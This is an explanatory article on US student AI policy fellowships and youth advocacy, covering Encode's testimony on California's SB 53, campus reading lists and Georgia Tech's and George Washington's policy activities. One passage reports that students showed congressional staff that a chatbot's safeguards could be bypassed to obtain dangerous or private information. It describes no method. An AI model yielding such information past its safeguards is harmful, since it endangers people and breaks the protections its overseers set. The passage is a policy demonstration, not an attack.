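# Student AI governance programmes and youth-led AI policy advocacy

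## What are student AI governance tracks and youth AI advocacy groups?

Student AI governance tracks and youth AI advocacy groups are two ways for students and other young people to take part in AI policy. A governance track is the part of a campus AI safety group's programme that covers law and policy rather than technical research. It usually centres on a reading and discussion group. A youth advocacy group is an organisation, founded or led by young people, that lobbies for laws on AI. The best known is Encode, which Sneha Revanur started in 2020 as a high-school student in California. Most of the activity is in the United States, though campus groups also exist elsewhere.

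Both belong to the wider field of AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use AI. *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, a recruitment page from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists regulation of the most advanced AI, AI economics, US-China relations and forecasting among the organisation's areas of expertise.

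### A weekly fellowship at Harvard

AISST, a group of undergraduate and graduate students at Harvard, runs a policy fellowship every semester. Campus policy fellowships like this one are selective reading and discussion groups that meet weekly for several weeks, not jobs. A fellow at GovAI, by contrast, spends a season on a project, such as a series of policy memos.

AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* describes an eight-week course in which small groups meet for two hours a week at AISST's office in Harvard Square, with lunch or dinner provided. Past rounds drew more than 100 applicants, and AISST accepted about half. They came from Harvard College, from the law, business and government schools, and from doctoral programmes at Harvard and MIT. Previous policy work helps an application, but AISST does not require it.

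AISST's *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online* advertised a 2025 programme in which in-person fellows did the reading during the meeting and had no homework, while online groups read for about an hour before a one-hour meeting. Many campus organisers prefer to have students read during the meeting because they often skip assigned reading at home. Fellows then discuss questions such as whether legal liability could make developers more careful, or how well US export controls have worked.

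Other campuses divide the subject differently. VAISI, at the University of Virginia, offers introductory fellowships in both AI safety and AI policy. MAIA, at MIT, teaches one general course that includes a look at policy, and in *Get Involved* it directs students who want more policy to the Harvard fellowship. Yale has a separate policy organisation, YAIPI, founded in 2023. It took in more than 40 fellows in one autumn, according to Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms*, while the university's AI safety group admitted 25 to its own fellowship.

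### Encode at a hearing in Sacramento

On 11 September 2025 a committee of the California State Assembly considered Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a bill by state senator Scott Wiener on safety at large AI developers. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed each side two witnesses, who had two minutes each. Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, was one of the two witnesses supporting the bill, and he introduced Encode as a "youth led advocacy organization".

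Billen told the committee that he had come to Sacramento a couple of weeks earlier with 20 high-school and college students, who wanted the state to act quickly. They thought AI was following the same path as unregulated social media. His main argument was that many companies had already publicly committed to basic safety testing and transparency, and SB 53 would be the first law to hold them to it. The other witness, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, spoke about another part of the bill, a publicly owned computing cluster called CalCompute.

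The other supporters, including a lobbyist for the AI company Anthropic, could give only a name, an organisation and a position. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations still opposed the bill unless Wiener changed it further. Members then questioned Wiener, not Billen. The vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked how they could know that the bill would not stifle innovation, and whether "nefarious" actors would obey it. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

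Revanur had also testified a year earlier. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) shows her, at 19, urging the committee to pass SB 1047, Wiener's previous and more demanding AI safety bill. She said that a handful of companies were shaping the future her generation would inherit, and that nobody could trust the industry to regulate itself.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

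The bills that Encode backed in those two hearings concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis for members, describes these as the largest and most powerful AI systems. A law needs a more precise definition, and legislators usually base it on the computing power used in training. The threshold in SB 53 is 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Wiener told the committee that the heaviest duties fall on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, while smaller companies that train such models have to disclose only basic safety details. SB 1047 also used a monetary threshold. In June 2024, Wiener said it targeted models that cost at least $100 million to train, and that none yet existed as far as anyone knew.

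Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm from AI, for example through biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. Each bill words it differently. Wiener summed up the harms in SB 1047 as nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or damage above $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 of 2026 covers cyberattacks, biological weapons development, major threats to infrastructure and autonomous criminal conduct, according to NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues” this session* (2026).

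Much of what worries the public about AI falls outside such definitions. At the 2025 hearing, Wiener mentioned chatbots that had pushed children towards suicide. Wiener said this was catastrophic for the family but might or might not count under SB 53.

### How a state bill becomes law

California's legislature, like that of almost every US state, has two houses. A legislator introduces a bill and becomes its author. Committees examine it, the whole house votes, and the other house repeats the process. If the second house changes the text, the first must agree to the changes. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. Two thirds of each house can override a veto, but in California this almost never happens.

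The Senate passed SB 53 37–0 in May 2025, and the Assembly committee first heard it in July. In September Wiener made large amendments on the Assembly floor, which under the Assembly's rules sent the bill back to the committee for the hearing on 11 September. The full Assembly passed it 45–7 the next day, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it later that month. The amendments came out of negotiations with Newsom's office, among others. There was reason to negotiate, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the year before. After that veto he convened a group of experts, whose report Wiener drew on for SB 53.

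Encode was a formal co-sponsor of both bills. In California, a sponsor is usually an outside organisation that formally backs a bill and helps its author draft, negotiate and promote it, whereas in the US Congress it is the member who introduces the bill. A co-sponsor in the Californian sense has no vote and cannot introduce or amend a bill itself. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the floor vote, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project under the heading "source".

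Co-sponsors are not guaranteed a chance to testify. Wiener gave both witness slots to co-sponsors in 2024 and again in 2025, but each time another co-sponsor could only state its name and position at the microphone. Co-sponsors also do much of their work outside the hearing room. Encode AI, as the organisation also calls itself, promoted SB 53 with its own press release, in which Revanur presented the bill as a "common-sense consensus".

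### What federal preemption means

Congress can override state AI laws or bar states from passing new ones, because a valid federal law outranks a state law under the US Constitution. Lawyers call this preemption. Where Congress has passed nothing, states are largely free to legislate, and supporters of state AI laws point to the lack of federal legislation. Wiener told the committee in 2025 that a single federal rule would be ideal, but that Congress had never passed even a basic data privacy law. NPR Illinois reported that supporters of SB 315 made much the same argument in Illinois in May 2026.

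Industry groups respond that every new state law adds to a patchwork of rules. In Axios' *Illinois lawmakers debate new AI guardrails* (2026), Zack Kahn of the American Innovators Network argues that differing state standards would kill startups without slowing the largest companies they compete with. However, the states have copied one another considerably. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to adopt a frontier AI safety law on the same basic template. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

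The Illinois act itself preempts local law by reserving AI regulation to the state, so cities and counties may not write their own rules. A single act of Congress preempting state laws could undo several years of an advocacy group's campaigning in state capitals.

### From one founder to a hundred organisers

Revanur founded the organisation, then called Encode Justice, in July 2020 in response to Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that score a defendant's risk. Encode later turned from a volunteer network of students into a professional lobby group.

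Many campus AI safety groups began inside student clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. In January 2021 the researcher Richard Ngo put together a reading course called AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). By spring 2022 groups at nine institutions were running it: Oxford, Cambridge, Georgia Tech, Virginia, Northwestern, MIT, Harvard, Stanford and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Participants met each week in groups of four to six for an hour and a half, after about two and a half hours of preparation. The course was about alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Only a handful of campus groups offered anything on governance at that point.

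Organisers knew of 16 universities with substantial AI safety activity in mid-2022, about 30 by that November and about 70 by late 2024. Later figures are harder to compare because they count different things. Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024, supports campus organisers through its Pathfinder programme. It reported 65 organisers from 51 universities in 11 countries for the autumn 2025 round. About a year later, Kairos (2026) reported more than 100 organisers a semester, up from 15 earlier in the programme.

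The newest count of campuses comes from the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a project that looks for students willing to start groups. In July 2026 it found that 37 of the top 100 US universities had a group. Duke, Johns Hopkins and the University of Pennsylvania were among those without. All these numbers come from people who organise or support the groups, and none separates out governance tracks, so they don't show how many campuses teach AI policy.

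### Members, aims and legal form

A campus group draws members from its university and the surrounding area. MAIA, for example, gives MIT students preference for its introductory course. Full membership is also open to others in the Boston area who have finished that course or have similar experience, and the group's board decides each case. Encode has no home campus and has included high-school students from the start. Its representatives to legislators now include professional staff.

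Campus groups mainly want to teach and to prepare people for work in the field. Pathfinder says its purpose is to help organisers and their members prepare for careers in AI safety and policy. These groups are not neutral, and AISST openly states that it considers catastrophic risk from AI one of the most important problems of our time. But a fellowship can present a halt to AI development, American dominance and an international agreement as rival strategies without settling on one, while a lobbyist at a hearing has to ask lawmakers to approve a specific text.

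Legally, a campus group is usually just a student club. MIT, for example, recognises MAIA as a student group. This recognition alone does not make a club a legal entity that can receive a grant, so an established nonprofit may hold and manage the money for it, which is called fiscal sponsorship. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative offers this to groups in Pathfinder. Kairos has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, for two years of work. Encode is itself a nonprofit and can employ lobbyists and formally back a bill, though US tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do.

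People move between these categories. Revanur studied at Williams College and then at Stanford while leading Encode. Some MAIA alumni work in policy and government, and some have gone to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) count at least 15 members of their group who moved into AI safety roles in a single academic year. Kairos noticed in 2026 that the most promising people in its programmes were becoming much more involved in politics, for example by canvassing for candidates who care about AI safety.

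## What do students read and discuss in a campus AI policy fellowship?

Most policy fellowships last six to eight weeks and cover how AI systems work, what could go wrong with them and what governments might do about it. They are similar across campuses because organisers borrow each other's reading lists, many of which are based on one online course.

### From the club fair to the last meeting

At Columbia, recruitment for autumn 2025 took less than three weeks. The event log of the Columbia AI Alignment Club (CAIAC), *News* (2025), lists a stall at the club fair on 5 September, an outdoor social on 10 September and the start of the fellowships on 22 September. Applications closed on 12 September. Columbia University also passed the call for applications on to its students in *Job Opportunity* (2025).

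As at Harvard, applicants need no background in policy, according to CAIAC's *Policy Fellowship*. The organisers put them in small cohorts based on when they are free. AISST also tries to group students with similar backgrounds. The Oxford group OAISI (2025) planned for five to eight people and one facilitator per cohort, while MAIA has about ten fellows and two facilitators in each section of its general course.

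The facilitator is usually an older student. AISST uses graduate students and senior undergraduates with experience in AI safety research or policy. Oxford paid its facilitators by the hour to arrange meetings, answer questions between sessions and bring snacks and printed readings. *Winter 2026 AI Governance Fellowship* (2026), from the AI Safety & Governance student group at Northwestern University, describes experienced facilitators as "a real bottleneck". In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh report that they had nobody to lead a governance course at the University of British Columbia, so they ran a drop-in policy reading group instead. It drew about five people a week and took its facilitators two to four hours a week to prepare.

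In a typical two-hour meeting, students read for the first hour and talk for the second. Brown's group follows this pattern in its policy programme (BAIST, 2026), and QuASI's *Reading Fellowships* describes the same split for a technical course in Queensland, with silent reading and a free dinner. Northwestern's meetings last only an hour, though students can stay for another 30 minutes. At UBC, food took most of the budget, even though the organisers bought basic meals at 10 to 13 Canadian dollars each.

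Graduates who want to continue have several options, but few are specific to policy. Columbia has research groups, and in November 2025 it held a student roundtable on getting into governance research. MAIA offers members a 24-hour office, weekly research discussions and, together with AISST, a weekend retreat each semester. Khire and colleagues write that Georgia Tech fellows who do not join the organising team have no "obvious next thing" to do. The organisers there set up six research projects but expect only two to produce something publishable. They then encouraged fellows to propose their own projects to outside mentors, but nobody went on to do one.

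### What organisers believed in 2024

Thirteen AI safety groups took part in a survey in 2024. In June, 13 current and prospective organisers from nine universities met online to discuss what such groups are for. Organisers at 11 universities were then asked for a two-page account of their methods, and seven sent one. The survey ended in August at OASIS 3.0, a workshop for people who run AI safety groups, where around 15 organisers voted on 21 claims about how to run one. The workshop discussed eight of the claims, mostly the more controversial ones.

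By 9 votes to 2, the organisers agreed that fellows should do the reading during the session. By the same margin they favoured accepting fewer than half of the applicants to introductory fellowships. They voted 3 to 9 against putting talent ahead of motivation when choosing fellows. On publicity, they agreed by 9 to 0.5 that advertising should explicitly mention catastrophic risk, but rejected by 3.5 to 8 the claim that outreach should be as truthful as possible, "including being ~doomy". (The published counts include half votes.)

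The last claim combined truthfulness with pessimism, so people who voted no could have been rejecting either one and were not necessarily endorsing dishonesty. Eight people asked to discuss it. The near-unanimous vote for naming catastrophic risk suggests that most organisers wanted to be open about their group's focus without dwelling on how pessimistic they were.

The survey recorded the opinions of a few people who had chosen to attend a workshop. Nobody compared groups that read in the session with groups that did not, and perhaps most groups at the time still set the reading as homework. The claims were also about AI safety groups in general, so they are limited evidence about policy fellowships.

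Newer evidence gives some support to reading during the session. Georgia Tech's fellows often skipped the required reading in 2025–26, and Khire and colleagues are considering moving it back into longer meetings. At the University of Buenos Aires, however, an organiser found that most participants read beforehand but almost nobody did the exercises.

Georgia Tech's experience offers less support for strict selection. In the autumn, 94 people applied for the policy fellowship and about 22 got in. In the spring, 27 applied and 21 got in. Khire and colleagues think they missed several very good applicants in the autumn because they lacked room. Because selection is unreliable, they advise groups to run more fellowships when enough applicants look promising. A group can accept under half of its applicants only if it has plenty of them, and interest often falls in the second semester.

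Policy cohorts at Georgia Tech ended at about 85% of their starting size, compared with 50% for technical cohorts. The two programmes also differed in size, selection and the share of students who attended online, so policy isn't necessarily the more engaging subject.

Students can finish a course without changing their career plans. In an anonymous survey, Lucy and Josh asked participants in UBC's technical course whether they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. They received 22 answers after the first session and 16 after the last, and the difference in stated intentions was small. The survey covered one course in one term, but few groups have published any before-and-after measurements. Josh had expected strong arguments about AI risk to be enough to redirect many students, and he took the result as evidence against that.

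### What the reading lists share

In an early spring version of AISST's syllabus, the first week explains machine learning through just under an hour of material. Students watch twelve and a half minutes of a video on neural networks, then read Ben Buchanan's paper on AI and national security, *The AI Triad* (21 minutes), an essay by Richard Ngo on recent progress (15 minutes) and an article with four charts on why progress is unlikely to slow down (8 minutes). The second week covers risks, the third safety standards and regulation, and the fourth audits and evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do and checks on the company that built it.

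In autumn 2025, BASIS at Berkeley used the same four items in its first week, with the same timings, and credited Harvard. It also added an opening meeting on the difference between AI safety and AI security. In the week on risks, it replaced an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard with a research paper by Ngo and others on the same problem.

By then Harvard had revised its own list. For summer 2025, AISST (2025) cut Buchanan's paper to a five-minute summary, dropped Ngo's essay and added a study of whether the growth in computing power behind AI can continue until 2030. In the week on risks, it added parts of an international scientific report that deal with jobs, the gap between rich and poor countries, and market concentration. In the week on regulation, it replaced a 55-minute paper on why frontier models need rules with newer work, including a survey of the powers that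 US agencies already have. The list still included an explanation of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump had revoked in January 2025.

Columbia's advertisement is also out of date. Its page for spring 2026 repeats, word for word, the four questions that AISST listed for its fellows in early 2025: how fast AI will progress, what the risks of misuse and misalignment are, how regulators can audit models for dangerous capabilities, and how hardware could stop malicious actors from building powerful models. By early 2026, AISST had replaced the questions on audits and hardware with five others, on overall strategy, liability, China, export controls and early steps such as mandatory disclosure.

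Other groups have moved further from Harvard's curriculum. Northwestern includes a session on preventing AI-assisted coups, in which a small group would use AI to seize power, and another on "power mapping", or working out who influences AI policy. In autumn 2025, Brown's programme followed Harvard's order of topics closely, and its stated aim was to equip students to begin a career in AI safety (BAIST, 2025). By the next term, the organisers had added a session on the Middle East and North Africa and changed their stated aim to helping students develop "a critical perspective".

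| Campus and term | Topics common to several campuses | Topics rare elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard, summer 2025 | Machine learning, misuse, loss of control, regulation, audits, chips | Jobs, the gap between countries |
| Columbia, spring 2026 | Pace of progress, misuse, misalignment, audits, chips | None advertised |
| Berkeley, autumn 2025 | Machine learning, misuse, alignment | AI safety compared with AI security |
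| Northwestern, winter 2026 | US, Chinese and EU rules, international policy | Warfare, coups, copyright, power mapping |
| Brown, spring 2026 | Audits, chips, US, EU and Chinese policy | Middle East and North Africa |

### BlueDot Impact's course

Much of the core curriculum that these fellowships share comes from an online course by BlueDot Impact, a British nonprofit that trains people for work on AI safety. A participant's week-by-week list, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (2023), includes three of the four items in Harvard's original first week and the main papers from Harvard's weeks on regulation and on audits. Brown's autumn 2025 programme follows the same sequence of topics: machine learning, risks, regulation, chips, other proposals and careers.

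Some of this overlap could be coincidence, since these texts were well known, but organisers also had good reason to start from the course. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023), which supports student groups, pointed them to the course's curriculum. BlueDot, which ran the course under the name AI Safety Fundamentals, invited student societies to run their own versions using its public reading list and session plans (AI Safety Fundamentals, *AI Governance Course*). At Nottingham, NAISI has separate technical and governance streams and says its governance sessions draw on the BlueDot course. Organisers at the 2024 workshop were almost evenly split, 6.5 to 6, on whether groups should avoid changing BlueDot's material too much.

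The course began as an 11-week online programme, which *AI Governance Fundamentals* introduced as a way to bring newcomers up to speed. For the 2023 round, BlueDot Impact (2023) planned eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by a four-week project, at about five hours a week. The reading began with the basics of machine learning, then covered catastrophic risks, standards, controls on AI chips, international agreements and careers. In 2024 the course was free and cost BlueDot roughly £600 per participant. BlueDot last updated this older version of the course in April 2025, according to its *Governance Course* (2025).

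BlueDot Impact then rebuilt its courses. Its *Course portfolio vision* (2025) says that after seeing the results of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model announced in December 2024, staff concluded that the courses were not comprehensive enough for what was coming. They interviewed more than 50 experts and adopted a "defence in depth" framework, which uses several independent safeguards in case one fails.

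The current version, BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*, takes about 40 hours over six days or six weeks. It expects some familiarity with AI and no longer opens with a week on machine learning. Students do much more of the work themselves. In *Independent Evaluations*, they compare three frontier models on several benchmarks and plan how to explain a combined score to a policymaker in 30 seconds. Later they map the institutions that hold power over AI, compare rival strategies and take a written position on a disputed question. In the final unit, *Finding Your Leverage Point*, they choose one action for the next 30 days, write a six-month plan and ask others for the strongest argument against it. BlueDot Impact still marks three of the course's five contested questions as work in progress.

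Campus groups that took their reading lists from the 2023 course use older, more introductory material than BlueDot now teaches. That material may be a better fit for a two-hour meeting with no homework, since each of BlueDot's current units needs four to five hours of preparation. But a reading list from 2023 leaves out most of the AI laws that states have since passed.

### A week on liability and chips

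MIT's *Week 7* is the governance session of an introductory AI safety fellowship whose earlier weeks are mostly technical. Its five core readings concern liability, computing power, US export controls and the range of tools available to regulators. Together they cover how governments and courts can influence the companies that build AI.

Liability means whoever causes harm has to pay for it. Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Both are hard to show with AI, because few accepted standards of care exist and the harm may occur only after another company has adapted the model or a user has misused it. Strict liability would make the developer pay even if it had been careful. Alternatively, a state legislature could write specific duties into law, so that developers know in advance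 what they must do.

One student might favour strict liability because developers know the most about their models and can best reduce the danger. Another might answer that no company could pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter the worst harms. A possible reply is to make insurance compulsory, since an insurer would want to inspect a developer before covering it. A third student might object that small developers could not afford the premiums.

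The readings on computing power describe how governments can act before harm occurs. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them. A government can therefore find out who has the chips, influence who gets them and cut off those who break the rules. The recommended readings include California's SB 53, which uses a computing power threshold. Developers learn to do more with less computing power, so dangerous models may eventually fall below any fixed threshold.

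Export controls are the example fellows can check against events. The US restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and fellows have to judge how well this has worked. Some may conclude that the controls preserve an American lead and should be tighter. Others may think the controls make a safety agreement harder to reach and push China to build its own chip industry.

A group could conclude that policymakers should use liability for harms that money can compensate and chip controls for the rest. It could equally decide that neither will work without a federal law, or that regulators don't yet know enough to choose.

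### Critics on the reading lists

The MIT list includes disagreement about liability. *We're not Ready for AI Liability* is a core reading, while *The Case for AI Liability* is only recommended. Readings that doubt AI could cause a catastrophe are harder to find. None of Harvard's core readings for the first three weeks of summer 2025 has as its main argument that such fears are exaggerated or that governments should leave frontier AI alone, and the same is true of Berkeley's readings for the first two weeks. Harvard's additions on jobs and market concentration widen the range of harms that students consider, but they do not challenge the case for worrying about catastrophe.

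BlueDot Impact now gives opponents more space, at least on the question of a pause. Core readings in its *When, if ever, should frontier development be slowed* include a statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing development. Students also read a draft treaty and Carlsmith's *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety*. Carlsmith argues that even if AI systems do most of the safety research, developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of AI is safe.

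For the opposing view, students read Nora Belrose's argument that a pause would backfire, and a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the best time to develop superintelligence, judged by the interests of people alive today. BlueDot tells them to consider whether their preferred restraint would delay important benefits, obstruct safety research or concentrate power. They then write roughly a page proposing a restraint or defending continued development, and answer the strongest objection from Belrose or Bostrom.

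The readings give less room to the more basic disagreement over whether AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that it will, but BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory* offers the essay only as optional reading. In *Face off*, also from BlueDot Impact, students compare a worldwide moratorium on frontier development with a plan for continued progress under verified safety conditions. They may reject both, but must then name a premise that the two plans share and explain what follows from rejecting it. The exercise is fair, but the core texts give less help to students who reject both plans than to those who pick one.

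Discussion can make up for some of this, depending on who takes part. AI Safety USC, at the University of Southern California, wants participants to develop their own views on AI risk instead of deferring to others. Organisers disagree about whether a campus group should try to be neutral at all.

Other university programmes focus on different concerns. The AI Governance Reading Group, run by students at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, meets every two weeks to discuss subjects such as algorithmic accountability, data justice and surveillance. At Harvard, the Berkman Klein Center's *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance* starts from the disagreement among three intellectual camps, including accelerationists, who expect AI to bring dramatic improvements.

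Many students would welcome a broader list. The founders of the UBC group included every kind of concern about AI, from deepfakes to extinction, with an emphasis on catastrophic risks. The members who worried most about extinction were soon consistently outnumbered, and most of the others wanted to talk more about present-day harms. Lucy and Josh describe the result as a tug-of-war. They advise founders who want to focus on catastrophic risk to start small and establish that focus in the group's culture before expanding.

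## What policy work do campus groups do beyond reading, and what does it achieve?

Some campus groups also answer government requests for comment, write policy memos, brief congressional staff, run crisis simulations, visit agencies and hold conferences. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative did several of these things in 2024–25, and the AI Policy Accelerator at George Washington University did others in spring 2026. Students in both groups gained experience and contacts, but neither group reports changing a law or an official decision.

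### Answering a request for information

A request for information is a US agency's public invitation to comment on a planned policy. Anyone may respond, so it is one of the easiest ways for students to put their views to the federal government.

On 6 February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Each commenter could send one response of up to 15 pages by 15 March. President Trump had ordered a plan to strengthen American dominance in AI and keep burdensome rules from holding back private companies, so a group worried about catastrophic risk was writing to officials with other priorities. The advocacy group CAIDP's guide, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), advised people to study what both the Trump and Biden administrations had already done.

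Georgia Tech's group answered this request and a second one, on a plan for federal AI research over the next three to five years. Yixiong and Parv write in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that the organisers put out a call for researchers and chose about 12 members, who spent roughly three weeks on "panicked meetings and writing". The work directly involved public policy students and faculty for the first time, and this collaboration became the group's governance working group. Yixiong and Parv recommend responding to such requests as a way for other groups to interest people on campus with few resources. A group can also build on the finished text in later work. Yixiong and Parv do not describe what their members recommended to the government.

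NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses to the first request. Officials may well read a careful comment from a technical university more closely than most, but there is no evidence that Georgia Tech's comment affected the plan. In the second request (Federal Register, 2025), officials promised to consider responses to the first as well. A group that answered in March could therefore influence the research plan even if it missed the new deadline of 29 May.

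### Legislators and their staff

In February 2025, members of the Georgia Tech group went to Washington for an exhibition on advanced AI with the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation. They showed congressional staff that users could get around a popular chatbot's safeguards and obtain dangerous or private information. Such a demonstration shows that a safeguard can fail, but not how often that happens, how much harm would follow or which law would help.

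Yixiong and Parv value the trip mainly for its benefits on campus. Publicising it raised the group's standing there and renewed interest in its governance work. Jason Green-Lowe, the head of the Center for AI Policy, also gave the keynote at the group's spring forum.

At a Georgia Tech conference on open-source software, members argued against publishing the weights of frontier models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run or modify it. Yixiong and Parv found most of the audience surprisingly receptive, although the talk was later described as "provocative".

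There is little sign that campus AI safety groups testified on state AI bills in 2025 or 2026, although state legislatures should be easier for students to reach than Congress. Neither Georgia Tech's group nor George Washington's reports having testified. The students who do appear in state records are often younger, and they talk about chatbots. The Colorado General Assembly received testimony from at least one fourth grader on HB26-1263, a 2026 chatbot bill. In Washington State, high-school students supported a bill on companion chatbots but asked for an exemption for classroom tools, according to a hearing summary on the website Citizen Portal.

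Members of campus groups may have testified as individuals without mentioning their group. A student club also has no staff to follow a bill through committee, whereas Encode has staff who can do this and bring students to the capitol at the right moment.

Universities can arrange meetings that would be hard for a club to get. *AI Policy Summer School seeks to build pipeline of AI experts*, from Brown's Watson School, describes a programme in which graduate students from several US universities met members of Congress and agency officials to discuss AI policy. Faculty and staff ran the programme, so it could draw on an institution's name and contacts.

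### A crisis simulation for professors

In April 2025 Georgia Tech's group ran a half-day simulation for researchers from the university and from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, its applied research arm. The organisers took an exercise by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, and simplified it for people who knew little about AI. The university's Model UN club helped.

Each participant played a government, a company such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or another organisation. The organisers gave them a stream of invented press releases and intelligence reports about rapid progress in AI, and the players had to debate and coordinate their responses. According to Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation*, one report described pathogens made with the help of AI spreading across Central Asia. The player representing China closed the country's borders and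 brought back lockdowns, which caused confusion and economic instability elsewhere in the game. As tension over Taiwan grew, the player representing OpenAI pushed for military contracts. The session ended with a discussion of how the pursuit of profit might distort information and speed up an arms race.

The simulation is better at making people think through a chain of events they have never considered, and at showing them where they lack a plan, than at predicting what governments would do. Parv Mahajan, who directed it, had not foreseen the Chinese player's move and thought it revealed a lot about how unprepared countries might react. That conclusion is too strong, because the player was an American academic improvising for an afternoon, and the move is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do.

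The game also attracted senior faculty, which few of the group's other activities did, though some of these professors thought its conditions were ridiculous. The university's news item, which Mahajan created, quotes two of the students who built the game and an undergraduate who took part, but no professor.

The following year the organisers met individually with about eight professors they had not worked with before. These meetings led to new research projects, and at least six faculty members agreed verbally to contribute to a research centre for AI safety. The dean of computing gave the idea the go-ahead. These results are more tangible than any the group has reported from the simulation.

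### How many Georgia Tech fellows stayed involved

Georgia Tech's group finds most of its active members through its introductory fellowship, which received more than 160 applications in 2024–25 and ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students. The fellowship was technical, so these numbers do not measure interest in policy.

Yixiong and Parv estimate that over 90% of the group's organisers and engaged members had been fellows, but that fewer than 20% of fellows became engaged members. Sixteen cohorts of that size make roughly 96 to 128 fellows, so at most about 25 stayed closely involved. This may be a good result for a group that mainly wants to find future organisers. Fellows who left may also have learned something useful, but the estimate doesn't measure that.

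By the next year, some members had moved into policy. Khire and colleagues report that members found positions at the Georgia House of Representatives, the American Enterprise Institute (a think tank) and the Horizon fellowship, which places people with technical expertise in government. Most of the other positions they list were in research. The group also helped organise a policy trip to Washington for organisers and promising members.

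When Georgia Tech's news service profiled the group in April 2026, the only policy projects it mentioned were the Capitol Hill demonstration, the federal comments and the simulation, all from the previous academic year. The group may have spent more of its time on research and recruitment in 2025–26.

### A new policy group at George Washington University

George Washington University is three blocks from the White House and sends many graduates into government, but it had no student group devoted to AI until January 2026, when a mathematics student in their last semester started the AI Policy Accelerator. The founder believed that the government badly needed people in both parties who understood AI, and wanted to prepare students for those jobs. Members did not have to share the founder's worries about catastrophic risk.

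The group was part of the campus chapter of the Alexander Hamilton Society, a national organisation for students interested in foreign policy careers. This gave it official status, social media channels and a network of students from the start. Recruitment still took until late February, about a third of the way through the semester.

Its public events included an introduction to AI policy and a session on the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Speakers from the Horizon Institute and TechCongress, two nonprofits that help technical people find government jobs, gave career advice. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute lectured on who should govern AI.

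Students also spent three hours at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They toured a laboratory that uses AI in materials science and talked for 45 minutes with a main author of NIST's framework for managing AI risks. A friend of a friend of the founder worked at the agency and helped arrange the visit.

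The most demanding activity was a writing fellowship. Each fellow chose a problem in AI policy and wrote a short memo recommending what a decision-maker should do about it. The fellows attended eight weekly 90-minute workshops, the first few of which brought everyone up to date on AI policy. After that, they did research between meetings and brought drafts for the others to criticise, then presented their memos at a final ceremony.

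Twelve people signed up, five finished, and a sixth planned to finish over the summer. One memo argued for reversing San Francisco's ban on AI rent pricing, and another proposed using language models to reduce forecasting failures in US intelligence. Fellows often missed workshops or arrived without doing the work, and several had to rush at the end.

The founder was disappointed with some of the memos from George Washington's writing fellowship and doubted that it had been worth anyone's time. The founder concluded that a reading group that encouraged interested members to write would have been more productive. A reading group would also have taken less work to run. The University of British Columbia's drop-in group needed only a few hours of preparation and drew about five people each week, the same number as finished the fellowship. But students skip reading too, and the five who finished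 the fellowship have a published memo to show an employer.

### Goals and results

At the start of the semester the founder privately wrote down four numerical goals.

| Measure | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active members | At least 20 | About 50 came to at least one event, about 12 came regularly |
| Major events | At least 4 | 5 |
| Members with jobs in technology policy or at think tanks | At least 4 | 3, with 3 more waiting to hear |
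| Members with published research papers | At least 5 | 5 |

The group set its targets in advance, which makes it harder to redefine success afterwards, but the targets left some room for interpretation. The five published papers appear to be the five fellowship memos, which the group published in its own online newsletter, so they did not have to satisfy an outside editor. The founder counted the jobs goal as probably met, although only three members had confirmed a role.

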